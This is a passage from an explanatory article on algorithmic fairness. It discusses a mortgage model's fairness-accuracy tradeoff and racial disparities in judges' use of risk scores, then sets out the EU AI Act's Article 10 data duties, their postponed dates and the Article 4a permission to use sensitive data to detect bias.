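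They find a similar pattern in an earlier mortgage study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai. A fairness constraint raised the number of Black applicants a model approved from 4,722 to 12,494, while overall accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points. "Accuracy" here meant agreement with lenders' past decisions. If those lenders discriminated, some of the disagreements are improvements. Others may be approvals of loans that borrowers would not have repaid, and the records can't show how many.

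A fairer score may also fail to make decisions fairer. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a study by Stevenson and Doleac of Virginia judges who used a risk assessment tool. The judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those they gave white defendants with the same risk score.

### What EU law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to address some of the diagnostic questions about the data they use to train and test "high-risk" systems. These include many tools for hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement.

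| Question | Duty |
|---|---|
| What is the true outcome? | State assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. |
| Who is missing? | Use sufficiently representative data, and identify gaps that prevent compliance. |
| Does recording differ by group? | Use data that are as complete and free of errors as possible, with suitable statistical properties for the people affected. |
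| What gap would remain? | Look for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps against them. |
| What caused it? | No specific duty, beyond examining how data were collected and where they came from. |

Under the article, developers should also pay particular attention to cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as in the feedback loops of predictive policing. The article doesn't specify how to measure bias or how much is acceptable.

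These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards meant to help developers comply were late. According to the National Law Review, the new date for tools used in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement is December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, it is August 2, 2028. In its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the European Commission expects the main stages of the law to be in place by then.

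Developers often need to know people's race or health to test for bias, but EU data protection law restricts the use of such information. *Article 4a* of the EU AI Act, added by the 2026 regulation, lets developers of high-risk systems use it in exceptional cases when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It also extends this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI. The safeguards are the same as under the earlier rule, which allowed such use only if other data, including artificial or anonymized data, would not be adequate. The permission is meant to apply before the duties do, so that developers can prepare.

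The requirements on representativeness and errors mainly address statistical bias. The duty to look for bias is broader. Article 10 defines the relevant biases by the harm they are likely to cause, so on the most natural reading the duty can cover structural bias even when the data are accurate. A lender with complete, accurate income figures would satisfy the rules on errors, but it would still have to check whether using those figures was likely to lead to illegal discrimination against women. If it was, the lender would have to take appropriate measures when handling the data. The article would not require employers to change the pay that the figures record.
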